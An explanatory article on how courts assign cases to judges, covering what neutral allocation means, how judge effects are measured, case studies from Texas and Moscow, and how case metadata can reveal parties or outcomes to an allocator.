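# Can Algorithmic Case Allocation Stay Neutral When Case Data Reveal Which Case It Is?

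## What a case allocator does and what neutral means

Case allocation is the step at which a court decides which judge or panel of judges will hear a newly filed case. A large court does this thousands of times a year. *Randomization in Adjudication* (Samaha, 2009) gives the example of the Southern District of New York, a federal trial court with 28 judgeships that took in more than 17,000 cases in 2007. A case allocator is the software and rules that make the choice. It reads recorded facts about the case (the case metadata), such as its category, filing time and the parties' names, identifies which judges are available, and returns a name.

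Allocation is mostly clerical work, but it can affect outcomes. In *AI, Judges and Judgement*, the former British justice secretary Buckland classes it as an administrative task but concedes that sending a case to a judge with particular expertise or biases could indirectly influence the result. He cites two American judges, one of whom granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and the other to 88%. If the two saw broadly similar applicants, most of that gap is a judge effect, meaning a difference in a case's expected outcome that comes from which judge hears it. Where judge effects are large, whoever controls the allocator has some control over outcomes, even without speaking to a judge.

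### Five ways to assign a case

The court's president, or chief judge, can choose which judge gets each case. In *Minimum Judicial Standards IV* (2014), a report by the European Network of Councils for the Judiciary (ENCJ), most of the countries surveyed allocated cases either this way or through an electronic system. A president can consider things that no form records, for instance that one judge has just finished a very similar trial. The same freedom makes it easy to steer cases to particular judges. After long debate, the network's project team concluded that presidents should apply set criteria, so that no assignment would rest on a value judgement.

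Under a fixed published rule, nobody chooses the judge for each case. The court announces in advance, for example, that judges will take new cases in rotation or that each judge will take certain subjects, and then follows that rule. Austria's constitution guarantees everyone a "lawful judge", and a fixed allocation made beforehand determines who that is. In 2009, American immigration courts with several judges were using rotation, and their manual called this "random".

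In a uniform random draw, every available judge has the same chance of getting the case. The Southern District's rule in 2009 required the clerk to draw at random and in public view, and lawyers could ask to watch. Judges who were ill or overburdened could be excluded from the draw. The draw pool is the set of judges who remain for a given case after all such exclusions.

In a draw weighted by workload, each case has a case weight, a number for how much work it should take, and the allocator keeps a running total of these weights, the load, for every judge. It then favours judges with lighter loads, either by raising their odds or by dropping the busiest judges from the pool. The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) published the *Case-Weighting Tool for Courts* (2025) for setting such weights. Poland's SLPS, the random allocation system of its ordinary courts,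 also takes workload into account.

The newest method uses a model trained on which judges handled which past cases, and how well by some chosen measure. It sends each new case to the judge with the best predicted score. According to *Algorithm as Manager* (Zuo, 2025), Chinese courts moved from human-led assignment to random or machine-learning systems between 2014 and 2020.

Many courts mix the methods. Navratil's *Practice of the case allocation system in Hungary* describes how some courts and branches of law there allocate cases by specialisation and others at random, under rules that can differ between courts.

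The methods need very different amounts of information about a case. A uniform draw can work without any, which Samaha counts among its attractions for judges. A weighted draw needs at least the case's category to look up the weight. A trained model needs whatever helps it predict, and this creates a problem because the facts a program can use to estimate how long a case will take are often the same ones it could use to estimate who will win.

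### A definition of neutral

Allocation is neutral when, within each published group of like cases, the judge drawn is statistically independent of anything that predicts the outcome. Write G for the group, J for the judge, and X for any fact that helps to predict the result, such as the claimant's law firm or the strength of the evidence. Then for every judge j, every group g and every value x,

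P(J = j | G = g, X = x) = P(J = j | G = g).

Once you know the group, in other words, learning X tells you nothing more about which judge the case will get.

The formula allows unequal odds. A part-time judge can have half a full-time colleague's chance of receiving a case, provided the ratio is the same for every case in the group. A strict judge also remains strict under neutral allocation, which only ensures that no kind of litigant meets that judge more often than chance and the published odds would produce.

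A court could satisfy the equation and still choose the judge for a particular company, by publishing a group called "claims by Zenith Properties" and giving it one judge. So the groups have to follow from the subject or the kind of work, and the court has to fix them before the cases arrive. Each group also needs more than one judge, because otherwise sorting a case into a group already picks the judge. Some courts have used groups of roughly this kind. In 2008, the federal trial court in Chicago drew at random only within predefined categories. Boundaries between courts also work like groups, because a claimant who can choose where to file is choosing a pool of judges.

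People often use "random" to mean neutral, but also to mean that nobody can predict the judge before filing or that nobody can change the draw. Samaha's terms help separate neutrality from unpredictability. A process is *statistically* random if every possible result is equally probable, and *epistemically* random if the results are equally probable as far as an observer can tell. It is *orthogonally* random if its rule has no connection with any sound basis for the decision, as when people thank colleagues in alphabetical order. Neutrality is similar to orthogonal randomness but stricter, while unpredictability depends on what observers know.

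### Four judges and eight claims

Suppose four judges hear eviction claims. Adler and Brandt often side with tenants, while Costa and Dunn usually side with landlords. One Monday, eight claims arrive. Four come from Zenith Properties, a large landlord with an experienced law firm, and four come from private owners.

*Rotation.* The judges take claims in the order Adler, Brandt, Costa, Dunn. If nobody files with the order in mind, this is neutral, because a claim's place in the queue has nothing to do with its merits. But the order is completely predictable, so lawyers can exploit it. Zenith's lawyer sees that Brandt took the last claim, files two at once to get Costa and Dunn, and waits for other people's claims to go to Adler and Brandt before filing again. This is judge shopping, and it makes the allocation no longer neutral even though the rule hasn't changed.

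An alphabetical rule sends claimants from A to F to Adler, and so on down to T to Z, who go to Dunn. A clerk cannot change an assignment without visibly breaking the rule. But the allocation isn't neutral, because everyone can predict the judge, and Zenith, a repeat claimant, always gets Dunn.

Suppose a locked program reads the law firm's name, then sends Zenith's claims to Costa or Dunn by an electronic coin toss and everyone else's to Adler or Brandt. No clerk can alter the draw, and a private owner filing for the first time has no idea which judge to expect. The allocation is still far from neutral, because the firm's name determines which two judges could get the case. Samaha gives the example of a die that an observer knows is loaded without knowing which way. The observer has no reason to think any number is likelier than another, even though the die is loaded.

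In the *repeatable draw*, the program picks a judge uniformly at random, but the clerk can cancel the result and draw again, an option meant for judges with a conflict of interest. The design is neutral and unpredictable, but staff can easily manipulate it. If half the judges are landlord-friendly, a clerk who wants one needs two draws on average and will get one within three draws seven times out of eight. If the system keeps only the last draw, the record of a manipulated allocation looks exactly like that of an honest one.

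It is hard to know how often insiders manipulate case allocation. ENCJ (2025) surveyed 19,136 judges from 32 judiciaries, and 6% believed that cases had been improperly assigned to particular judges to influence the outcome, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *European survey shows alarming threats to rule of law*. This figure measures belief, and judges may miss some manipulation or suspect it where there was none.

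The allocation of these eight claims also can't show whether the procedure is neutral. A uniform random draw has a one in sixteen chance of sending all four Zenith claims to Costa or Dunn. One lopsided week is therefore weak evidence of bias, though a lopsided year would be stronger.

### Equal load, equal odds and a good match

Courts want three further things from an allocator, but they cannot fully have all three. Suppose four judges have equal loads and each eviction claim has a weight of 1. One of the judges, Adler, is then assigned a fraud trial with a weight of 10.

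If the court requires equal odds, Adler keeps drawing a quarter of all new claims and stays, on average, ten points busier than the other judges. If it requires equal load, Adler gets no new claims until Brandt, Costa and Dunn have taken ten each. For those thirty claims, the tenant's chance of a tenant-friendly judge drops from one half to one third, because Brandt is the only such judge among the three. The allocation is still neutral among the thirty, as long as nobody chose when to file. But anyone who follows the docket knows that Adler is out, so landlords have a reason to file before Adler returns.

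Now suppose that only Brandt can easily read company accounts. Matching each case to the best-suited judge then sends every fraud case to Brandt. Fraud litigants no longer have their judge drawn at random, and Brandt's view of fraud becomes the court's view. The extra cases also push Brandt out of the eviction pool, so tenants lose their other sympathetic judge.

Samaha's compromise is a stratified lottery, in which officials decide which judges suit which types of case, then draw at random among those judges. Once Costa is also trained in accounts, fraud becomes a published group with two judges, and the draw between them can be neutral. Judges are matched to cases slightly less well than before, and their workloads still need correcting, but by much less.

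Official standards tend to list these goals without ranking them, so whoever configures the software has to rank them. ENCJ's list includes the complexity of the case, the judge's competence, experience and specialism, workload, impartiality and public perception. The project team behind the list had decided that every judge is a competent professional whose individual features should not affect the quality of the work, which is hard to reconcile with listing competence. According to Pearl FM Radio's *Joint Court of Justice adopts Code of Case Allocation*, the Joint Court of Justice in the Dutch Caribbean adopted a code that names impartiality, expertise and timely processing together.

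### Why draw judges by lot at all

Samaha starts from the puzzle that courts punish judges who decide cases by chance, yet assign judges to cases by lottery every day. In 2003 Michigan's highest court censured Helen Brown, a family judge, after a father and his children's grandparents could not agree on who would have the children on Christmas Eve and who on Christmas Day. Brown urged them to settle, found their arguments equally compelling, and ordered a coin flip. She also faced a second charge, so the coin flip may not explain the whole sanction. Where judges differ, assigning them by lottery also leaves the result partly to chance. Samaha notes that the rates at which immigration judges in New York City granted asylum ranged from 5% to 90%.

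Drawing a judge at random differs from deciding a case by coin flip because the judge still has to hear the evidence and give reasons, but Samaha doubts that this difference matters much. The assignment can settle a hard case as surely as a coin flip, and nobody gives the litigant a reason for it. He accepts the tension between allowing random assignment and banning coin-flip decisions, and defends both rules by their consequences. The ban is crude, but judges free to toss coins might do so to clear their dockets, and the public would take it badly.

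He offers three defences of assigning judges by lottery. Good judging is scarce and a court cannot divide it among all litigants, so giving each an equal chance of it is fair. A random draw also gives litigants the mix of judges that the appointments process produced, whereas a discretionary system would let insiders rearrange it. Finally, a lottery creates a natural experiment, because if each judge gets a similar mix of cases, researchers can trace differences in results to the judges.

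The first defence is stronger for ideology than for competence, as Samaha admits. An equal chance of drawing a judge who does not understand the case still risks errors that a better match would avoid. His answer, apart from the stratified lottery, is that a random draw spares the court from writing a contested theory of what makes a good judge into its assignment rules. That point still applies, because a trained model that picks the "best" judge has to contain such a theory, even if it is only that good judges close cases quickly.

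The alternative he takes most seriously is to let the parties choose their judge by striking or ranking candidates, as they do with arbitrators. This might keep cases away from ideological or incompetent judges. But popular judges would be overloaded, lazy judges would cultivate a bad reputation to avoid cases, and a judge who suits the two litigants may not suit others bound by the precedent.

Two of the three defences depend on neutrality. An allocator that favours some litigants distributes judges unfairly and spoils the experiment. Unequal odds do less damage because researchers can correct for them if they know them, but the thirty tenants who filed while Adler was out still had slightly worse odds.

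### Where software allocates cases

By 2026 software was doing much of this work. In *Hardwiring Justice*, the retired American judge MacKenzie (2026) writes that most courts rely on case management systems to assign cases, and that these systems increasingly use automated rules and analytics to categorise and prioritise them. A Council of Europe study of workload systems in seven countries describes random allocation in Poland and a points system built into Croatian courts' case management software. Coverage is uneven, and eucrim's *Spotlight 2025 EU Justice Scoreboard* reports room for improvement in electronic systems that distribute cases automatically by objective criteria. The European Commission's *2026 EU Justice Scoreboard* (2026) lists fair workload allocation among the things digital tools can help courts achieve.

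Like courts, asylum bodies, benefit tribunals and patent offices send similar files to officials who may decide them differently. When Samaha wrote in 2009, American agencies assigned cases in different ways. The immigration courts rotated cases among their judges. The Social Security Administration had no central rule for disability appeals and left assignment to the chief judge of each hearing office. The patent office sent applications to specialised technology units and from there to individual examiners, which favours a good match between application and examiner over an equal chance of assignment.

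## Measuring how much it matters who hears the case

A litigant gains from a steered assignment only if the judges differ. Let p be a litigant's chance of winning before the judge they want, p̄ their average chance across the draw pool, and S the sum in dispute. Getting that judge instead of an honest draw is then worth roughly

S × (p − p̄).

If a judge is 12 percentage points more likely than the pool average to grant a €100,000 claim, getting that judge is worth an expected €12,000 to the claimant. A court can use the same calculation to decide how much protection its allocator needs. If its judges barely differ, nobody has much reason to bribe a clerk or study the software.

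Estimating p is difficult because a judge who grants 60% of claims may be generous or may simply have received strong claims. Random assignment mostly rules out the second explanation, because it gives every judge a similar mix of cases. Criminologists in New Jersey used this idea in 1932 to compare trial judges. Among convicted defendants assigned at random, the harshest judge imprisoned 57.7% and the most lenient 33.6%, as Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie (2025) recount in *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics*.

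The comparison only works between judges who could have received the same cases. If some judges handle weekend arrests and others handle weekday arrests, a gap between the two groups may come from differences between their defendants. The American patent office has the same problem because it first sorts applications by technology into specialist units. Within a unit, the choice of examiner is close to random, so researchers compare each examiner with others in the same unit and year. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) calls the result relative leniency, which in the simplest case is the examiner's approval rate minus the unit's.

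### How far chance alone separates judges

A judge's observed grant rate is a poor estimate of their long-run rate when they have decided few cases. If the long-run rate is p, the observed rate over n cases has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a judge who grants 45% of claims in the long run and has decided 50, the standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55/50) ≈ 0.07, or about 7 percentage points, so the observed rate would fall between 31% and 59% about 95% of the time.

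If 20 judges all have a long-run rate of exactly 45% and hear 50 cases each, the judge who looks most generous will, on average, be about 26 points above the one who looks strictest, by chance alone. The top judge will seem about 13 points more generous than the court's average, and the formula above would value that judge at €13,000 on a €100,000 claim, when the true value is zero. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also warn that estimation noise tends to make decision-makers seem to vary more than they do.

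The usual remedy is to shrink each judge's rate towards the average, and to shrink it more when the judge has decided fewer cases. Suppose the observed rates in a court have a standard deviation of 10 points, or a variance of 100. With 50 cases per judge, chance contributes a variance of about 7² = 49, so real differences account for the other 51. About half of any judge's distance from the average is therefore likely to be real. If the court grants 36% of claims overall and one judge granted 23 out of 50, or 46%, the best guess for that judge is about 41%. For a judge who granted 230 out of 500, the raw rate is the same, but chance contributes a variance of only about 5. About 91% of the distance is then likely to be real, and the best guess is about 45%.

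Shrinking makes the estimates more accurate on average, but it can hide a judge who is a real outlier and has decided few cases. More data is better where a court has it. If two judges truly differ by 5 points, each needs about 800 decisions before the expected gap is twice its standard error. In their own study of bail, Chyn and colleagues kept only judges with at least 200 cases. At a 45% rate, 200 cases still leave a standard error of 3.5 points.

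### Sentencing and asylum

If the two New Jersey judges had each sentenced 50 people, the standard error of the 24-point gap between them would be nearly 10 points, and some of the gap would certainly be luck because they were the extremes of a larger group. With 500 people each, the standard error would be about 3 points and the gap could hardly be chance. Even with more cases, the comparison could be misleading because the rates cover only convicted defendants. If a judge also influenced who was convicted, the two groups may have differed by the time of sentencing.

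Chance cannot explain the asylum figures in the previous section. For the two American judges who granted asylum to 5% and 88% of Colombian applicants, the gap would have a standard error of under 6 points even with only 50 decisions each. Comparing applicants of one nationality removes one difference between the judges' cases, but the judges may still have seen different shares of applicants with lawyers or good documents. If both sat in the same court and it rotated cases between them, that would mostly remove this concern.

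The gap between the two most extreme judges is also a poor guide to policy. A litigant who steers a case to a favoured judge instead of accepting a random draw gains only the difference between that judge's rate and the average, which is often much smaller than the gap between the extremes. A court that wants to know how much steering could affect outcomes should therefore look at the whole spread of shrunken rates.

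### The leave-one-out rate and what follows a decision

A judge's decision can have effects for years, and these effects are part of the value of steering a case to a particular judge. Economists estimate them with the leniency design, which compares people who happened to get lenient judges with similar people who happened to get strict ones.

A hypothetical court randomly assigns 1,000 defendants to each of two bail judges. The strict judge detains 60% before trial and the lenient one 40%. Courts later convict 56% of the strict judge's defendants and 52% of the lenient judge's. The two groups were alike at the start, so the extra 4 points of convictions must come from the extra 20 points of detention. Dividing 4 by 20 gives 0.2, so detention raised the chance of conviction by 20 percentage points for defendants whom the strict judge would detain and the lenient one would release. This method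 doesn't measure the effect on defendants whom both judges would detain or both would release.

With many judges, researchers give each case a number for how lenient its judge is. The obvious choice is the judge's overall rate, but that rate includes the case itself. In the extreme, a judge with a single case has a rate of either 0% or 100%, which is just the result of that case. The number then reflects how strong the case was, which is exactly what the random assignment should have removed. So researchers leave the case out:

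leave-one-out rate for case i = (the judge's total grants − the result of case i) / (the judge's cases − 1),

where the result is 1 for a grant and 0 for a refusal. For a judge with 23 grants in 50 cases, a granted case gets 22/49, or 44.9%, and a refused case gets 23/49, or 46.9%. The effect of a grant on a later outcome is then

effect = Cov(later outcome, leave-one-out rate) / Cov(grant, leave-one-out rate).

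This is the same division as in the bail example, spread over all the judges at once.

Leaving the case out of a judge's rate matters most when there are many judges with few cases each. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues give a rule of thumb based on the F statistic, which measures how strongly the judge's identity predicts the decision compared with chance. If the rate includes the case, the bias is roughly that of a naive comparison divided by the expected F, so at an expected F of 4, about a quarter of the original bias remains.

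The simple leave-one-out rate can also fail when the researcher adjusts for the groups within which the court assigned cases at random. The adjustment subtracts the group's average, which includes the omitted case and so brings it back in. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend the unbiased jackknife estimator, which leaves the case out of the adjustment as well, and Chyn and colleagues suggest it as the default. If a court assigns cases in batches, for example by giving one judge everything filed on a certain day, the researcher has to leave out the whole batch.

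Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues tried the methods on 32,514 first patent applications by American startups, of which examiners approved 65%. Startups whose first application succeeded later filed more patent applications and had more approved. The conventional method pulled the estimates towards the naive comparison. Its standard errors were a quarter to a third the size of the unbiased estimator's, so the weaker method looked much more precise.

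Chyn and colleagues count at least 136 studies that use some form of this design, on subjects including bankruptcy, foster care and disability benefits.

### Three assumptions

The leniency design needs random assignment, at least within known groups. This requirement is close to the previous section's definition of neutral allocation, so any bias in the allocator also biases the research.

It also needs *exclusion*, meaning that the judge affects the later outcome only through the decision under study. Suppose the bail judge also decides whether a defendant gets a court-appointed lawyer. The extra convictions might then come from the lack of a lawyer, and the calculation above would wrongly attribute them to detention. With patents, the concern is speed, since a slow examiner may hurt a startup even if the patent is eventually granted. These other effects complicate research on detention,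 and they also mean that an allocator's choice of judge or examiner matters for more than the main decision.

The third assumption is *monotonicity*: if a lenient judge would detain a particular defendant, any stricter judge would too. In other words, all judges rank the cases in the same order and differ only in the threshold they set for detention. This is a strong assumption, because judges may care about different things and some may make more mistakes than others. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a study of radiologists in which differences in skill explained about 40% of the variation in how often they made a diagnosis.

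Suppose that in the eviction court from the previous section, Adler mostly sides with tenants over unpaid rent and with landlords over disrepair, while Brandt does the reverse, and each rules for tenants half the time overall. A ranking by leniency would then show no judge effect between them. But an allocator that uses the type of claim could send every tenant to the judge who is less sympathetic in that kind of case. The gap between average rates can therefore badly understate how much someone could gain by steering individual cases.

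Much of the recent criticism concerns this assumption. *Judging Judge Fixed Effects* (Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie, 2019; journal version 2023) starts from the idea that two equally lenient judges who rank cases alike should produce the same average later outcomes. The paper turns this into a statistical test and applies it to pre-trial release in Miami. It also proposes a weaker condition, average monotonicity, which roughly requires that the judges who would detain a given defendant be stricter on average than those who would not, though individual pairs of judges may be exceptions.

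Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design*, built a stricter test that uses more of the information in the data. When they applied it to criminal cases that Stevenson had studied in 2018, it rejected the design's assumptions for robbery, drug selling and drug possession. A rejection doesn't show which assumption failed. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues point out that a rejection in tests of this kind could result from non-random assignment or from judges ranking cases differently.

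They propose testing average monotonicity by looking for impossible estimates. The design can estimate what share of the people affected by the choice of judge have some trait, such as a previous conviction. If the estimate is below 0% or above 100%, something is wrong. They concede that this test will catch only gross failures.

It is less clear how much the failures matter in practice. Judges who sit in panels decide the same case together, so their disagreements are visible. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite Sigstad (2026), which found that such judges rank cases differently, but not by enough to seriously distort the estimates. That is reassuring for research on average effects, but the risk remains in the Adler and Brandt example, where the steering exploits those differences.

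### The Western District of Texas

Litigants' efforts to get a particular judge are another measure of how much the judge matters. Alan Albright, a former patent litigator, joined the federal trial court for the Western District of Texas in September 2018. He chose to sit in Waco, where he was the only judge, and the court's rules gave him every civil case filed there. Anyone with grounds to sue for patent infringement in the district could choose him by filing in Waco. Before he arrived, the whole district received fewer than six patent suits a month. In the year before July 2022, it received about 76 a month, more than a quarter of all patent suits in the United States.

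On 25 July 2022 the district's chief judge ordered that new patent cases filed in Waco be assigned at random among twelve judges across the district. In *Do Judicial Assignments Matter?*, Ganglmair, Helmers and Love (2024) treated the order as an experiment, comparing monthly filings in the Western District with those in other federal trial courts before and after it, to avoid mistaking a national fall in patent suits for an effect of the draw. Albright's share of the new cases fell from 100% to 11%, and monthly filings fell from 76 to 22. Most of the companies that had been suing in Waco stopped filing there.

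These figures leave out related cases, which are new suits by the same plaintiff over a patent already before one of the judges. Those suits skip the draw and go to the judge with the earlier case, who in 2022 was usually Albright. *Judge Albright Still Gets Most West Texas Patent Cases*, by the patent data company RPX, reports that filings partly recovered by the end of that year and that Albright still received a disproportionate number. The omission of related cases probably explains most of the difference between the two accounts.

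It is also unclear how many of the missing suits moved to other courts and how many were never filed. Ganglmair and colleagues saw no clear rise in other courts up to October 2023 and concluded that plaintiffs had mostly stopped suing. But earlier work by two of them suggests that about two thirds of the suits Albright attracted would otherwise have gone to another court. And according to Bloomberg Law's *Patent Cases Clog Texas Federal Court as Certainty Search Shifts* (2026), the random draw led plaintiffs to file in large numbers in another federal court in Texas. The fall in Waco filings is still solid evidence that plaintiffs valued the choice of judge.

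Before the order, nobody could fairly compare Albright's cases with his colleagues', because plaintiffs had picked him. A plaintiff with a weak software patent, for instance, had a particular reason to file in Waco. After the order, the court assigned judges at random, and a check of 21 characteristics of the parties and patents showed that only one was associated with being assigned to Albright, and only weakly. The table compares his cases with those of the other judges.

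| Outcome | Albright compared with the other judges | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled trial date | 212 days earlier | 27 |
| Scheduled hearing on the meaning of the patent | 100 days earlier | 35 |
| Defendant asks to pause the case during a patent office review | 1.8 points less often | 198 |
| Defendant argues that the subject matter cannot be patented | 2.4 points less often | 198 |
| Defendant asks to move the case to another court | no clear difference | 198 |
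| Case settles | no clear difference | 176 |

The early trial dates can be valuable to a plaintiff. A defendant can ask the patent office to cancel the patent, but the office needs about 18 months and has often refused to start a review when a trial would come first. So a judge can affect a patent suit by choosing when to hold the trial, and a court that measures only win rates would miss this effect.

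The comparison between the judges uses far less data than the estimate of the fall in filings. If Albright's share of the 27 cases with a trial date matched his share of the draw, the estimate of 212 days depends on about three of his cases. The differences in defendants' requests involve a handful of motions. Settlement terms are usually confidential, so plaintiffs may also have won better settlements in Albright's cases without the data showing it. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, helped fund the study. The published version, *Randomly Albright* (Helmers, Ganglmair and Love, 2026), reports the same main pattern.

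### Moscow's commercial courts

In Texas everyone knew which judge to look for. The judge's effect is harder to measure in the commercial courts of Moscow and its surrounding region, where the judges looked much the same on average. These courts introduced electronic assignment in 2007. Staff put each case in a category, and the software chooses a judge with the right specialism, mostly at random but with some allowance for workload and the complexity of the case.

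Szakonyi and Gans-Morse (2024), in the preliminary draft *Corruption and Property Rights*, collected about 2 million cases that 366 judges in these courts heard between 2011 and 2018. To find judges who might take bribes, they compared the judges' public declarations of income and property with records of luxury cars. They flagged 42 judges (11.5%) who had left a luxury car off the declaration or whose family's cars were worth more than twice the family's yearly income.

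The main analysis covers 109,797 disputes between private companies and the state, each over more than $100. Across all of them, companies did no better before a flagged judge, but in the 3,923 disputes over more than $1 million, they won about 9 percentage points more often before one. Szakonyi and Gans-Morse explain the pattern by arguing that bribery in a small case isn't worth the risk to either side.

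The 9-point figure is probably too high. Szakonyi and Gans-Morse chose the $1 million cut-off after seeing in the same data that the effect became statistically clear at about that size, and choosing a cut-off this way tends to exaggerate the effect. In their other model, where the effect grows smoothly with the sum in dispute, it is about 4 points for a $1 million case and 6 points for a $10 million case. The flag is also only a sign of corruption, since a flagged judge could have inherited money or have a generous relative.

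Even on the lower estimates, an audit that checks only averages could miss manipulation of the allocator. The large disputes made up less than 4% of the cases. Someone who steered only those would gain nearly all there was to gain, while the flagged judges' overall rates and caseloads would look ordinary. Auditors therefore need to estimate judge effects separately for high-value cases, although these estimates are the noisiest because there are so few such cases.

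### Which judge is right

None of these studies can show which of two judges decides correctly. Chyn and colleagues explain the reason with a simple model of bail. A judge detains a defendant if the chance of misconduct, such as fleeing or committing a crime before trial, is above a threshold:

threshold = b / (a + b + c).

Here a is how bad the judge thinks it is to release someone who then misbehaves, b is how bad it is to detain someone who would have behaved, and c is the value of detaining someone who would have misbehaved. A judge who sets a and b at 1 and c at 0 detains defendants whose chance of misconduct is above 50%. If another judge sets b at 3 instead, treating wrongful detention as three times as bad as wrongful release, the threshold is 75%. When a defendant has a 60% chance of misconduct, the first judge orders detention and the second orders release, and neither has made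 an error of fact. Judges can also differ because one reads the evidence better, and a gap in detention rates alone is not enough to tell which difference caused it.

Outside checks help only a little. Szakonyi and Gans-Morse looked at appeals, on the theory that senior judges would overturn bad rulings. In the large disputes, losing parties seemed to appeal against flagged judges about 5 points more often, but the estimate was imprecise, and the evidence that higher courts reversed those judges more often was weak. A court can therefore use its own estimates to decide how much protection the draw needs, but they don't justify sending more cases to the judges whose rates it prefers.

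### When the allocator has shaped the data

All the estimates in this section assume that cases were allocated to judges neutrally, so an allocator that isn't neutral also makes the estimates unreliable. Suppose Adler and Costa apply identical standards, and each would grant 80% of strong claims and 20% of weak ones. If each gets 50 strong and 50 weak claims, both grant 50%. If the software instead sends Adler 70 strong and 30 weak claims, and Costa the reverse, Adler grants 62 and Costa 38. This 24-point gap is as large as the one in New Jersey, even though the judge effect is zero.

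The error can also make the more generous judge look less generous. Say Adler grants 90% of strong claims and 30% of weak ones, while Costa grants 70% and 10%. If strong and weak claims are equally common, a neutral draw would lead Adler to grant 60% overall and Costa 40%. But if the software sends 70% of the weak claims to Adler and 70% of the strong ones to Costa, Adler grants 48% and Costa 52%. Leaving out one case at a time doesn't help, because the rest of each judge's record is skewed the same way.

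In Moscow, some plaintiffs reportedly filed several copies of the same suit and paid the court fee only for the copy that reached the judge they wanted. Szakonyi and Gans-Morse found that flagged and unflagged judges had received similar cases on almost every measure. But the data don't show which filings plaintiffs had abandoned, so the comparison could not rule out this kind of selection.

A court should therefore check the draw with balance tests, which compare the cases each judge received, before it relies on its judges' rates. If the published odds differed between cases, the analysis must also account for them, so the allocator should record the odds for every draw. If staff could override the draw during a known period, it is safer to estimate judge effects from cases assigned outside that period.

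## Deciding which case data the allocator may see

Software can favour a litigant only if it can tell that litigant's cases from other people's. How easily it can do so depends on the case metadata the court gives it, so the court has to choose the fields before it sets weights or designs the draw. For each field, the court should ask whether someone could use it to work out who is involved or how the case will probably end.

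### One filing, field by field

Suppose Zenith Properties, the large landlord from the eviction example, sues a tenant over unpaid rent. The court's system records a time stamp, a case number, a category, the parties, the law firm, the amount claimed, the page count and a short free-text summary.

A time stamp can help identify the claimant, because a large claimant may file in batches. Four eviction claims that arrive within a minute probably come from one landlord. Timing can also be a clue to the merits, since a claimant who files on the last day before a legal deadline may have prepared the claim in a hurry.

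If a court numbers cases in order of arrival, the case number also indicates when a case arrived, as the time stamp does. The number's format can reveal more. *Assessing deanonymisation risk in unstructured text* (Evert, 2025), a talk on German court judgments, describes how volunteers identified an insurance company from the format of a case reference.

The case category is hard to leave out, because courts use it to specialise and to set case weights. But it also gives some information about the result. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) forecast whether 102,721 American civil cases would end in a plaintiff win, a plaintiff loss or a settlement. Claims for injury and similar harm were the easiest to forecast, while business, patent and property disputes were among the hardest. A very narrow category can also identify a party. For example,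 if a town has only one district heating company, the category "district heating charges" identifies the defendant.

The parties' names are the obvious risk, but even a label such as "company" or "individual" is informative. In the forecasts by Lera and colleagues, only the results of similar earlier cases were stronger predictors than the types of party, the choice between state and federal court and the sum claimed.

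The law firm is a typical proxy, a permitted data field that stands in for a forbidden one. The locked program in the eviction example used Zenith's law firm to pick out Zenith's claims. Outsiders can often make the same link. Dutch courts, for example, replace private litigants' names in published judgments but keep the lawyers' names, according to *Open Data, Privacy, and Fair Information Principles* (2025).

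An exact sum such as €4,237.18 almost identifies a case, because anyone who has seen the letter demanding the rent can match the two. The rough size of the sum also matters. In the Moscow study, companies did better before judges with unexplained luxury cars only when the dispute was large.

A page count can identify a law firm that uses templates. If all of Zenith's claims are 14 pages long and those of private owners range from 3 to 60, a 14-page claim is probably Zenith's.

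Free text can contain all of the above, along with addresses, events and habits of phrasing. Evert's volunteers identified a city from the local rent index quoted in a judgment. The five strongest predictors in Lera and colleagues' study all came from comparing a case's documents with those of earlier cases.

### Why deleting the names is not enough

A court might delete the parties' names and pass on the rest. Suppose it has 12 categories, 40 law firms and 250 filing days a year. That gives 12 × 40 × 250 = 120,000 possible combinations for only 5,000 filings. If the filings fell evenly over the combinations, the chance that a given filing shared its combination with no other would be

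(1 − 1/120,000)^4,999 ≈ 96%.

Real filings cluster, which lowers the figure. If five large firms file half of all cases, 500 each, and work in only two categories, each of their cases has about a 37% chance of being unique. The other firms' cases still have a 98% chance, so about two thirds of all filings remain unique.

A unique combination of case data identifies a case to anyone with a list that links the combination to the case. If the court publishes a register of new cases with dates and lawyers, everyone has that list. The same arithmetic explains why postcode, birth date and sex together single out 87% of the American population, a well-known finding cited in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026).

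Coarser fields help a great deal, as the table shows for the evenly spread court.

| The allocator receives | Possible combinations | Filings per combination | Unique filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category, firm, day | 120,000 | 0.04 | 96% |
| Category, firm, month | 5,760 | 0.9 | 42% |
| Category, day | 3,000 | 1.7 | 19% |
| Category, month | 144 | 35 | almost none |

Even the last row doesn't guarantee safety. If Zenith filed 30 of the 35 evictions in March, then six out of seven cases listed as "eviction, March" are Zenith's, although no filing in the group is unique.

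Blurred dates also protect less when someone can link several records to the same person. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested this on film ratings that Netflix had released without names. They took two of a person's ratings, moved the dates by up to 21 days, changed half of the scores by one star, and asked a language model to find that person among 1,000 anonymous records. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of attempts, against 56% for the standard statistical method, and in 95% when given four ratings. Claude 4.5 did no better than the statistical method with two ratings but reached 97% with four. A film title reveals much more than one of 12 case categories, so a court shouldn't expect rates this high from two filings. But Zenith files hundreds of claims a year, and each one adds to the pattern that could identify it.

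### A test for the leak

The most direct way to find out what the permitted fields give away is to try to exploit them. The court takes several years of past filings and keeps only the fields that the allocator would receive. It trains a model on the older filings to predict something the allocator has no business using, such as the claimant, the law firm or the result. Then it tries the model on the newer filings and compares it with a baseline:

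leak = share guessed correctly from the permitted fields − share guessed correctly from the published group alone.

The baseline uses the group because neutral allocation compares cases within a group. Write F for the permitted fields, G for the group and X for the fact that the allocator should not use. If

P(X = x | G = g, F = f) = P(X = x | G = g)

for every value of f, the fields add nothing about X once you know the group. A program that picks the judge from those fields and an honest random number then cannot make the choice depend on X, however someone writes or alters its code. The reverse doesn't hold, since a uniform draw is neutral even if the program receives every party's name. The leak test therefore measures how much an allocator could do with its data, while a balance test on finished allocations looks for what it actually did.

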